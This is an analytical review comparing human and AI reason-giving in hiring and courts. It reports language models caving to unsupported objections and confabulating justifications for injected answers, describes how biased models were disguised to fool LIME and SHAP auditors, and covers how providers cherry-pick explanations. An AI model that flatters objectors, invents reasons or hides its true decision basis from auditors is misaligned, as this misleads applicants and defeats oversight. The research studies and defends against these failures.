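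The models were much less steady when the message described their choice correctly but said, without giving a reason, that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4 per cent across thirteen models. Wu left out the other two because a coding error had given them a different message. Most models could therefore report their choice correctly but gave it up as soon as someone objected. Wu did not test people in the same way, so the study cannot show whether they would have held out longer. All fifteen models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

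### Models that keep to an answer they can see

In other conditions, models can stick to their first answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two figures was the latitude of a city. Each model then received advice, supposedly from another model whose accuracy was stated, and gave a final answer. In some trials the model could see its first answer, while in others the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

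Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank or agreed with it, the model never changed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the choice-supportive bias in people, who tend to favour an option because they have already chosen it. This comparison of visible and hidden answers alone does not show that ownership matters, since a model might favour any answer it is shown. Testing whether ownership matters requires showing the same answer under another model's name.

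The researchers also worked out how far the advice should have changed the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes's rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

Agreement from the same adviser should raise the model's confidence by 10 percentage points, to 0.90, while disagreement should lower it by 17 points. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models gave far too much weight to opposing advice compared with supporting advice. A model can thus keep an answer because that answer is visible and still adjust too much when contradicted.

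Explanations also follow an answer that is already in the conversation. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two open models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state and could not have made a different choice each time. But when Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten.

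In another version, Shkolnikov let the model pick an option at random and added that option to the conversation. The model then kept to it in about 99 per cent of cases, and its explanations supported the option even though it had been picked at random. When Shkolnikov instead supplied both a choice and a reason at the start, the model repeated that reason. Ou (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* that models with a false belief about what a user had asked sometimes defended that belief by inventing a mistake by the user.

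These results only partly settle whether a language model's reason for rejecting one candidate affects how it assesses the next in the same conversation. Its earlier choice can affect what it writes later, but the experiments returned to the same question each time, as the Swedish ones did, and did not test whether a reason given for one case changes the decision in a new one. If it does, the order of the applicants could matter. An applicant assessed just after another was rejected for "lack of experience" might do worse than she would in a new conversation.

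### Lasting, carrying over and responding to criticism

A stated reason can affect later conduct in several ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a stated choice in the same session | Often, even when the choice was not theirs | Often, if the choice is still in the text and nobody objects |
| Keeping to it in a later, separate session | Sometimes: political opinions moved for a week, but a change in preference for faces did not last | Only if something carries the choice over, such as stored text or further training |
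| Changing in response to criticism | Not tested in these experiments | Most of Wu's models gave way to disagreement that came without a reason |

People and models differ most clearly across separate sessions. A person keeps her memories between sessions, but a language model that is no longer being trained retains nothing from earlier conversations unless it is included in the text the model receives. If the second firm's model assesses each CV in a new conversation, the reason it gave the 25-year-old cannot influence how it treats the next applicant. The firm could change this by saving the model's reasons and including them in later conversations, but it would have to decide which ones to save, since a bad reason could influence later decisions as easily as a good one.

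Training can also carry a preference from one conversation to another. Plunkett and colleagues trained random preferences into two models, which then used them in separate conversations. However, reinforcement learning from human feedback usually records only which answer a person preferred, so the person's reason is lost even if the preference affects the model.

Wu measured how errors in such records affect reward models, which learn from people's choices to score answers and then guide the training of a language model. Wu deliberately reversed some of the recorded choices. Reversing 16 per cent of them halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers in a smaller reward model, while a larger one required 33 per cent. Smaller numbers of reversals hardly affected accuracy, the usual test. With 10 per cent of the choices reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by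 0.9 percentage points. Ordinary training does not reverse people's choices, so these figures measure how much harm wrong records would do, not how common they are.

The recruiter was supposed to have the advantage when responding to criticism, but the Swedish experiments cannot confirm this because the experimenters deliberately avoided arguing with participants. Those who corrected a false answer were correcting a record of their opinions, and no one had accused them of inconsistency.

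Giving way to criticism is also different from responding to it well. Suppose an applicant points out that the model rejected her for lack of experience but accepted someone with less, and the model reverses its decision. This looks like the self-correction that Peters describes. But if the model would also have reversed its decision after a false complaint, the inconsistency did not cause the reversal. A firm that used such a model would favour applicants who complain.

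### An experiment that would compare them fairly

To test whether reasons guide later decisions, researchers could extend the comparison in which recruiters and language models choose between pairs of CVs. They would first estimate from these choices how much weight each recruiter and model gave to experience, age and other features. A random half of the recruiters and models would then have to explain some of their choices, while the rest would only confirm theirs. All of them would then choose between new applicants, again including unusual ones like the career changer.

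If stated reasons guide later decisions, recruiters who cited experience should then give it more weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average weight on experience rises from 0.20 to 0.35 among recruiters who had to give reasons, and from 0.20 to 0.25 among those who did not. Giving reasons would then account for 0.10 of the increase, and practice or something else for the remaining 0.05. The researchers would need to compare everyone in the two groups, including recruiters whose reasons did not concern experience. Otherwise they would have the same problem as Strandberg and colleagues, whose clearest result came from a partly self-selected group. They should also measure the weight on age, which need not fall when the weight on experience rises.

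The test of criticism would need both fair and unfair objections. The critic would sometimes point to a real inconsistency and sometimes to one that did not exist, in the same tone and with the same confidence. Again with invented figures:

| | Changes the decision after a fair objection | Changes it after an unfair objection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
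| Language model | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

The model in this example changes its decisions far more often, but the recruiters are better at telling when they should.

The researchers should take the most care with memory, because it favored the models in Wu's study and the people in the comparison between Morris's choosers and Plunkett's models. They could run the experiment once with a written record of earlier decisions and reasons available to everyone, and once without. Without the record, the recruiters would return after a week and the model would start a new conversation. The recruiters would still remember some of what they had said, and the researchers should not try to prevent this, because an applicant who relies on a recruiter's word relies partly on the recruiter remembering it.

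## Whether having to answer to others makes human reasons truer

A recruiter who expects questions about a rejection can make sure that lack of experience really decides the case, or he can look for a reason that his questioners will accept. Either may satisfy them, but only the first makes his explanation more faithful. Peters assumes that social pressure mostly leads people to do the first. The choice blindness experiments could not test this, because nobody in them challenged the participants' reasons. Psychologists have studied this question as accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to others who can criticise, reverse or punish it.

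### When an audience improves thinking

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and found that it can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. They concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves, when they don't know what the audience thinks, and when the audience will judge how they reached the decision, not just its outcome. It also helps if the audience is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask.

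In 1983, Philip Tetlock tested whether it matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgment. His participants read the evidence in a criminal case, in varying orders, and then judged whether the defendant was guilty. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict did not give too much weight to whatever they had read first, but those who were told only after reading, or who never had to justify it, did. If accountability had affected only what people said, a late warning should have worked as well as an early one, since they could still adjust their answer. The early warning therefore seems to have changed how people read the evidence. A rejected applicant complains after the recruiter has made his decision, so her complaint can improve that decision only if he expected it when he opened her CV.

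In another experiment from 1983, Tetlock asked people for their views on issues such as capital punishment and defence spending. Some expected to justify their views to a liberal, some to a conservative, and some to a person whose politics they didn't know. Those who knew the listener's politics moved their stated opinions towards the listener's, while those who didn't know thought about the issues in a more complex way and considered more than one side. With Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, Tetlock later found that people who had already committed to an opinion used their thinking to defend it instead.

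Some of the evidence on judging the process comes from business decisions. People often put more into a failing choice to vindicate it. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had students choose which of a brewery's products to support, told them that the product had done badly, and asked them to divide up more money. Students who expected to be assessed on how they made their decisions put less of it into that product than students who expected to be assessed on the results.

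Outside these conditions, accountability can do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from how many hours they studied and from details irrelevant to grades. The irrelevant details weakened people's predictions, and did so more when people expected to justify their predictions. An accountable recruiter might similarly read the whole CV more carefully, including irrelevant details such as hobbies. Randall Gordon and colleagues reported in 1989 that accountability increased age stereotyping in judgments of job applicants, which is what the 25-year-old applicant is worried about.

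People at work also usually know what their audience wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement among staff from several advertising agencies. Having to answer to colleagues sometimes led them to stress information those colleagues found acceptable over information that was objectively more accurate. Holding people accountable for their decision process does not necessarily solve this. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the experiments that favour this approach but also notes their blind spots. An obvious risk is that people learn to produce the paperwork of a good process, since a recruiter can tick "experience considered" on a form after he has made up his mind.

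Experiments on students may also be a poor guide to professionals. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 31 American federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. The students decided according to the law and not their sympathies, while the judges did the opposite. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) argues that we can plausibly learn about real courts only from fairly realistic experiments, in particular those with real judges.

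### What judges weigh and what they say they weigh

Judges and magistrates are accountable in most of the ways Peters has in mind. They work in public, and lawyers argue with them. If this kind of feedback made reasons faithful, the considerations that judges and magistrates endorse should predict their rulings.

Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, compared how San Diego judges set bail in invented cases and in real hearings. They first gave 18 judges eight invented robbery cases each. The cases differed in the defendant's criminal record, his ties to the area, and the bail that the prosecution and defence recommended. Observers then sat in on 106 real hearings before five of these judges and recorded the same information, along with the seriousness of the crime.

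| | Invented cases | Real hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to the area | Largest effect | No separate effect |
| Criminal record | Smaller effect | No separate effect |
| Prosecution's recommendation | Second-largest effect | By far the best predictor |
| Defence's recommendation | No detectable effect | Clear effect |
| Seriousness of the crime | Not varied | Small effect, after leaving out four murder cases |

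When deciding cases on paper, the judges set bail at about $2,800 for defendants with weak ties and about $1,700 for those with strong ties. This is sensible, because bail is supposed to make people come back for trial. In court, bail depended almost entirely on the lawyers' recommendations. With murder cases excluded, the five factors together accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in bail.

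The judges may have been trying to make a good impression on a researcher. They could also have assumed that the lawyers had already considered a defendant's ties, but the lawyers' recommendations depended mainly on how serious the crime was. A defendant who relied on what the judges did on paper would therefore have spent his hearing proving he had a job and a family nearby, when he needed the prosecutor to recommend a lower figure.

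Sentencing looked similar. Ebbesen and Konecni (1981), in *Process of Sentencing Adult Felons*, coded more than 400 hearings and 1,000 court files. The probation officer's recommendation appeared to determine the sentence, and arguments at the hearing had little effect. The recommendation reflected the seriousness of the crime, the offender's record and whether he was in jail or out on bail. A judge who cited the crime and the record would thus name real causes but omit that the probation officer had weighed them. Konecni and Ebbesen (1982), in *Analysis of the Sentencing System*, also used interviews, a questionnaire, rating scales and three simulations, and each gave a different picture of how judges decide. Ebbesen and Konecni (1985), in *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System*, concluded that decision-makers across the system follow different policies from the ones they believe they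 follow.

In England, magistrates, most of them unpaid volunteers without legal training, decide whether a defendant waits for the next hearing at home or in custody. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and Jailing the Fast and Frugal Way*, gave 81 magistrates 27 invented cases that varied nine facts, including the offence, the defendant's bail record, gender and race, and what the prosecution had asked for. She used each magistrate's decisions to rank the facts by how much they mattered, then compared this ranking with the magistrate's own. The average agreement was 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For 61 magistrates, a rule based on a single fact described their decisions best, but only 13 of the 61 named that fact as the most important. The magistrates tended to overstate their use of facts that the law mentions and understate their use of facts such as gender.

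The figure of 0.09 probably understates how well magistrates know their own reasons. Dhami had to estimate the order of nine facts from 27 decisions, and some magistrates decided differently when they saw the same case twice. Her simple rules predicted only about 65 per cent of the volunteers' decisions in new cases, although there were just two possible outcomes. If the rules describe the magistrates poorly, a magistrate who disagrees with them might be right. Morris and colleagues, who found much better self-knowledge, had 100 choices from each person. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, compared similar models on 639 case files and did not reproduce Dhami's finding that the simple rule did better than a model weighing several factors.

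Dhami's observations in two real courts are harder to dismiss. Over 342 decisions, rules that used at most three facts correctly predicted the decision in about 92 per cent of new cases in one court and 86 per cent in the other. In the first court, magistrates were likely to impose conditions or custody if the prosecution had asked for either, or if an earlier court or the police had imposed either. About half the magistrates replied when Dhami asked what mattered to them. They mostly listed the considerations in the Bail Act, and none in either court mentioned the police decision.

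These magistrates also seldom had to defend a reason, because they seldom gave one. Dhami's observers heard reasons in open court in 20 per cent of cases in one court and 13 per cent in the other. More than twenty years later, the law reform charity JUSTICE observed 742 hearings, and its *Remand Decision Making in the Magistrates Court* (2023) reports that magistrates still rarely gave reasons, despite a legal duty to do so. The magistrates' poor self-knowledge is therefore weak evidence against Peters, who expects reasons to regulate conduct only where people state them and others respond. The rarity of stated reasons does count against assuming that an official with a duty to explain gets such responses.

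### Acceptable reasons for decisions made on other grounds

In some experiments, judges write down their reasons, so researchers can compare these with a cause the researchers controlled. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international criminal tribunal. The researchers varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 per cent between defendants. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, along with other legal and policy considerations, and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

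A similar experiment in China produced the reverse mismatch. The country's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as a basis for judgment, apart from a small set of official "Guiding Cases", and most Chinese judges say in surveys that precedent matters little to them. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, randomly gave 48 Chinese judges one of three precedents. When the precedent strongly favoured the defendant, 60 per cent of the judges overturned his conviction, compared with 18 per cent when it weakly favoured him and 14 per cent when it went weakly against him. The judges spent three times as long reading the precedent as reading the statute, but only 29 per cent mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

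American judges thus cited a precedent that had made no difference to them, and most Chinese judges left out one that had. In both countries, judges gave the kind of reasons their legal audience accepts. The Chinese judges may have known what influenced them, so this need not be confabulation, but readers of the judgment are misled either way.

In experiments with serving Chinese judges, Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that facts that should not have mattered changed the rulings. The judges then justified the results by interpreting legal standards strategically, adjusting whether a law applied, finding or denying that one event had caused another, and drawing different conclusions from the same facts. Each of these is a normal part of legal reasoning, so an appeal court would struggle to spot the improper influence.

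### Writing the reasons first

Writing reasons before reaching a verdict may matter more than having an audience. In four experiments, Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, gave 184 Chinese judges cases in which sympathy conflicted with the law. In one, a poor man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hit someone, who spent 56 days in hospital. The law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. Judges who wrote their reasons before giving a verdict followed the law more closely than judges who gave the verdict first. Telling judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously had no detectable effect, but Liu notes that this may have been too mild a form of publicity to test the idea.

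*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), a later study, supports this. Judges who had to write reasons first were less affected by a biasing stimulus, and making judges wait and think had a similar effect. Much of the benefit may therefore come from slowing down, which the recruiter could do on his own. When judges delegated the writing, as some do to their clerks, their biases grew stronger.

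*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a Shenzhen court that works in the less promising order. Judges make an initial decision, a language model writes reasons for it, and the judges revise those reasons. Liu and Li expect this pattern to last. Liu's experiment on delegation was not about software, but this arrangement gives a judge a fluent defence of her first impression before she has had to write one herself.

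### Pay awards in a large firm

The sociologist Emilio Castilla published the best-known field evidence in 2015, using pay records from a large American company with almost 9,000 employees. Managers there based raises partly on performance ratings. Women, ethnic minorities and employees born abroad received smaller raises than white American-born men with the same ratings, jobs, units and supervisors. A manager who said that he paid for performance was therefore giving a reason that was only partly true.

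The company then made managers answerable for how they distributed the awards and made information about their decisions more visible inside the firm, and the gap shrank. Here accountability changed what managers did, and their stated reasons came closer to their real ones, much as Peters would predict.

Castilla compared one company before and after the reform, so other changes could have contributed. The company also introduced accountability and visibility at the same time. His study also shows that the type of check matters a great deal, since the gap appeared only when someone compared thousands of awards.

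### Two views of what critics do

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reason badly alone and better in company because reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and judging others' arguments. On their account, people look for support for what they already think, and they put little effort into it because a listener will soon object if the argument is weak. They are more demanding when judging other people's arguments.

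Mercier tested this with Emmanuel Trouche and two of the Swedish choice blindness researchers. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments, then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was their own. Of those who did not recognise it, 56 per cent rejected it in one experiment and 58 per cent in another, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer was wrong. Discussion can also have a large effect. In a study by David Moshman and Molly Geil that Mercier and Sperber often cite, 9 per cent of students working alone solved a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, compared with 75 per cent of groups.

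If a recruiter says he rejected a candidate for having only one year of experience, his colleagues can show him that one year is plenty, just as anyone can recognise the answer to a puzzle once somebody explains it. But they can't tell from his argument whether experience was why he rejected the candidate. Discussion of this kind improves justification, but it makes an explanation more faithful only if the recruiter changes his decision when his argument fails. If he keeps the decision and finds a better argument, his colleagues have helped him hide the real reason.

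In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries more about who the critics are. He argues that experts often act on reasons that outsiders lack the training or experience to understand. Experts who must explain themselves to the public can invent reasons it will accept, a danger Nguyen takes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. Or they can limit themselves to decisions they can justify in public terms, in which case their explanations are true but they stop using some of their expertise. One of Nguyen's examples is rating charities by how little they spend on administration, which donors find easy to understand but which is a poor measure of how much good a charity does.

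The Chinese judges who left precedent out of their reasons fit the first possibility. Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making* describes a study that gives some evidence for the second. Judges who had to give written justifications took a more formal approach to the law and relied less on their discretion to do what seemed fair. Liu counts a similar shift as an improvement because it kept sympathy out of the verdict, but Nguyen would ask whether that sympathy had been a response to something that mattered.

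He accepts that transparency also exposes corruption and prejudice, and thinks there is a trade-off between exposing them and letting experts use what they know. Whether the recruiter's firm would lose anything under a rule that he may reject applicants only on published criteria depends on what his unexplained hunches are based on. If he has learned to recognise people who will be good at the job, the firm will lose some of them. The rule does no harm to the firm or the applicants if his hunches are based on age.

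### Feedback that favours truth

Critics can catch a false reason most easily when the same person makes many similar decisions. Suppose a recruiter says he chooses applicants by experience, but among those with one year of experience, he interviews 6 out of 10 who are over thirty and 3 out of 10 who are younger. If age made no difference to him, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. If he interviews 60 out of 100 and 30 out of 100, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, although the groups might still differ in other ways. A judge who hears one unusual case a year might not decide enough cases in her whole career for critics to show that her reasons were false.

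Someone also has to keep the records and have access to them. The records should include the reason for each decision, written before the verdict and specific enough to be wrong. A later decision can contradict "less than two years of relevant experience" but can hardly contradict "not the right fit." The records also need facts that the recruiter never cites, such as age, or nobody will be able to find the pattern.

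The critics need to know the work well enough to understand a good reason, but they should not be so close to the recruiter that they share his prejudices or he knows what will please them. After he has made each batch of decisions, the firm could randomly choose an experienced recruiter from another office to review them. This would come close to the unknown, informed audience that Lerner and Tetlock recommend, and it would partly answer Nguyen's complaint about explaining oneself to people outside the field.

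Finally, criticism has to carry a penalty, and the penalty has to target the right behaviour. The English magistrates lost little by giving no reasons. But a recruiter who faces a certain reprimand for admitting that age influenced him, and a small risk of a larger one for denying it, may well deny it. The firm would do better to treat an early admission leniently and to penalise people who keep giving a reason after the records have contradicted it. Until the records contradict him, a penalty can do little about a recruiter who sincerely believes what he writes.

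## How errors in algorithmic explanations are found and corrected

If a recruiter makes enough similar decisions, his colleagues can check the reasons he gives against his records. Suppose the hiring model at the second firm scores applicants by age while its letters cite lack of experience. This error could last for years because the explainer does not affect the scoring, and each applicant sees only her own letter, in which nothing looks wrong. The firm could compare the letters with the scores, but it chose the explainer and benefits when nobody disputes the letters.

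In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) regard conflicting interests as the main problem. Developers who use an explainer to find faults in their own model want it to be accurate, whereas a bank that has refused someone a loan wants an explanation the applicant can't use against it. Bordt and colleagues add that people learn to trust an expert over many dealings, and would eventually stop trusting one who gave a false explanation. A rejected applicant, however, may deal with the bank only once.

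### A biased model that looked harmless

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested how far a dishonest organisation could exploit an explainer. They built models that decided by race or gender alone, then disguised them so that LIME and SHAP would give a harmless feature as the main reason. This works because both explainers test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real people. A model can therefore discriminate against real people but ignore race and gender in the artificial cases. The proof that LIME gives no weight to unused features doesn't prevent this, because the disguised model doesn't use race in the cases on which LIME tests it.

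The researchers used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, and kept a tenth of each set for testing. The table gives the results when the disguise relied on one harmless feature.

| | Defendants | Communities | Loan applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which LIME put the harmless feature first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Cases in which SHAP no longer put race or gender first | 84% | 100% | 85% |
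| Decisions that matched the original biased model, LIME disguise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Decisions that matched the original biased model, SHAP disguise | 91% | 75% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool. The disguise designed to fool it changed up to a quarter of the model's decisions, so the disguised model no longer discriminated exactly as the original had. When the disguise used two harmless features, it removed race from first place in SHAP's explanations in only 67 per cent of cases for defendants and 71 per cent for communities.

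The experiment shows what a determined organisation could do, but it doesn't measure how often organisations do it. A firm can also send misleading letters by accident, for example if its explainer never receives applicants' ages.

### Explainers that disagree

A firm could run several explainers and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always compared several explainers, and 21 had often found that the explanations conflicted. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

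Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement in several ways. Suppose one explainer lists an applicant's experience, certificate and grades as the top three factors, in that order, and another lists grades, experience and references. They share two of the three features, so their "feature agreement" is 0.67. Neither shared feature is in the same position on both lists, so their "rank agreement" is 0.

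The researchers compared six explainers on four data sets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. For a program that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions of an image mattered, with a correlation of 0.90. But disagreement tended to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model, so the explainers were least consistent on the models that people most need explained.

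Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of answers, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

LIME and SHAP can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. That is plausible when many features interact, but some explanations are still false. For example, Slack's original models used only race or gender, so an explanation that cited any other feature was false.

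Bordt and colleagues also found that explanations can look equally reasonable whether or not a model has learned anything. They trained one model to recognise breast cancer with 96 per cent accuracy and another of the same kind on random diagnoses. SHAP's explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

Even a true explanation can mislead if a company has picked it from many. The EU's highest court has suggested that a company could tell people how different personal data would have changed their result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each person in the German loan data.

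In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a woman whose bank tells her that she would have got a loan with 10,000 euros more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. The bank had said it preferred explanations that change as few facts as possible, so by its own rule it should have given her the explanation based on gender.

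Hinns and colleagues then simulated a provider that secretly avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor had the provider's code and could check whether each explanation was the best one under the provider's stated rule. When that rule was to change the fewest features, none of the first ten cases revealed the deception, but eight of the first 100 did. At that rate, an auditor checking ten random cases would miss the deception about 43 per cent of the time. When the stated rule was to make the smallest overall change, ten cases were enough to reveal it.

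A clever provider would therefore look at the possible explanations first, then announce a rule that favoured the one it preferred. Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should rely less on catching selective explanations afterwards and more on standard, reproducible procedures. For instance, a regulator could require a lender to register its rule for choosing explanations before it rejects any applicants.

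### What outsiders can check

Rejected applicants could pool their letters and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove that this may take an enormous number of people. An explanation like LIME's describes how the model treats applicants similar to one person, so checking it requires several decisions about such applicants. If "similar" means falling in the same half of all applicants on each of 20 unrelated features, only about one applicant in a million would qualify. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot check such explanations in complex settings, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Explanations that cover a larger group of applicants are easier to check.

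*XAudit* (2022) reports more encouraging results. In its experiments, explanations greatly reduced the average number of questions an auditor had to ask a model. But it leaves incorrect explanations, the ones an applicant has to worry about, to later research.

Another difficulty is that a single explanation, even a true one, reveals little about the model. Suppose a letter correctly states that four more years of experience would have got the applicant an interview. If the model can be as complicated as the firm likes, it might still reject someone with five more years. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves this point formally. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows the models the firm might be using to a simpler set. By this definition, counterfactual explanations are uninformative about smooth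 models in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no questions.

The definition is demanding, since an explanation can count as uninformative even when the applicant has learned something true about one possible CV. It also suggests adding guarantees as a remedy. SHAP becomes informative if the firm guarantees that its decision tree uses only a few questions, and some other explanations become informative if the firm guarantees that they hold for everyone similar to the applicant. Günther and colleagues doubt that current explanations would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act without such guarantees.

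Newer checks can catch some manipulation. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents AXE, a method that tests an explanation on real cases only. AXE finds the real people most similar on the features listed as most important in the explanation, then measures how well the model's decisions about them predict its decision in the case being explained. Rawal and colleagues recreated Slack's manipulations in ten models. AXE scored the true explanation above the misleading ones every time, whereas two older measures, which rely on artificial changes to the data, failed in half of their 20 tests.

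This is progress against one kind of deception, but the models in the test decided by a single feature. AXE also gives a high score to any feature that predicts the model's decisions well, so it would score age and experience the same in the hiring files where the two always changed together. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports proofs that no post hoc method is guaranteed to expose every unfair model, although audits can still be useful in practice.

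### Letting an explanation change the model

Peters argues that an explainer cannot alter the model it explains. This is true of LIME as firms normally use it, but developers can build the missing connection. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained neural networks to give correct answers without relying on features that people had marked as irrelevant. In simplified form, training minimises

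prediction error + λ × reliance on the marked features.

Reliance here means how much the model's output would change if a marked feature changed slightly, and λ sets how heavily this reliance counts. Suppose the second firm marks age as irrelevant and training can produce either of two models (the figures are invented).

| | Prediction error | Reliance on age | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
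| Model that uses age | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Model that uses experience | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Ordinary training, with λ at zero, prefers the model that uses age. With λ at 1, it prefers the one that uses experience.

Ross and colleagues first tried this on tiny coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one based on the corner pixels and one on the top row. Without guidance, the network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5 per cent of the data, but only 50 if every round of training included some of them.

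Ross and colleagues then added grey patches to pictures of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network got 99.6 per cent of the training pictures right but only 55 per cent of the test pictures. Without patches, the same kind of network had scored 98 per cent in training and 96 per cent in testing. Explanations showed that the network was using the patches, and Ross and colleagues report that penalising it for doing so overcame the problem.

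Peters expects a model constrained by its explanations to lose accuracy, and in one sense he is right. A network that ignores the patches gives up a clue that works perfectly in the training pictures. If the firm's past recruiters disliked young applicants, a model that ignores age will match their decisions less often. The firm would record this as a loss of accuracy, although the model had only become worse at repeating their prejudice. The loss is more serious if people mark the wrong features. When Ross and colleagues penalised both of the rules that worked for the coloured images, the network did no better than guessing.

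The model may also use a substitute for a forbidden feature, such as the year an applicant left school. Ross and colleagues suggest a way to look for substitutes when nobody knows which features to mark. Developers train a model, then train another that is penalised for using the features the first relied on most, and repeat this until accuracy falls sharply. An expert can then choose among several accurate models that rely on different features.

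Other researchers have let people make corrections as they go. In 2015 Todd Kulesza and colleagues built a program that sorted messages and showed how much each word counted, and users could change these weights directly. These users understood the program 52 per cent better than users of an ordinary one and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. But the program was simple enough for its explanations to describe what it did, so the result may not carry over to a neural network. In 2020 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues worked with a neural network that was supposed to detect disease in sugar beet leaves but was partly relying on the gel around the samples. After a plant scientist marked the gel as irrelevant, retraining made the network rely on the leaves. This method takes an expert's time and only works if the expert can see that a reason is wrong, which is easier with gel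 in a photograph than with a suspicious combination of postcode and school.

These methods show that explanations can guide a model's later decisions, though only when someone judges the reasons and runs the training. Developers can also use training to make explanations look more reliable than they are. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explainers as adjustable during training. Reducing it may make a model easier to work with, but two explainers can agree on the wrong feature, and the firm would then have lost a warning sign.

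The accuracy of a language model's explanations depends heavily on what its training rewards. Plunkett and colleagues made their models' reports more accurate by training the models on correct reports. A developer without correct reports could instead reward explanations that help an observer predict the model's answers to altered questions. Rewarding explanations that human raters approve of is easier, but it can teach a model to conceal reasons the raters would dislike.

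### Running the same case again

An examiner who can run cases through the hiring model doesn't have to trust any explainer. In the earlier example, the 25-year-old scored 30 against a pass mark of 50. The examiner changes her experience to six years, leaves her age at 25, and the score stays at 30. He then restores her real experience, changes her age to 30, and the score rises to 60. These two runs show that the letter was false and that she would have passed if she had been five years older.

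Nobody can do this with a recruiter, who will probably remember a CV if he sees it again with a different age, and may guess what the test is about. Researchers can instead send matched CVs to different employers. In an American experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out about 5,000 invented CVs, and those with typically white names received 50 per cent more calls than those with typically black names. This was strong evidence of discrimination across many employers, but an individual applicant could not tell from it whether her name had decided her case.

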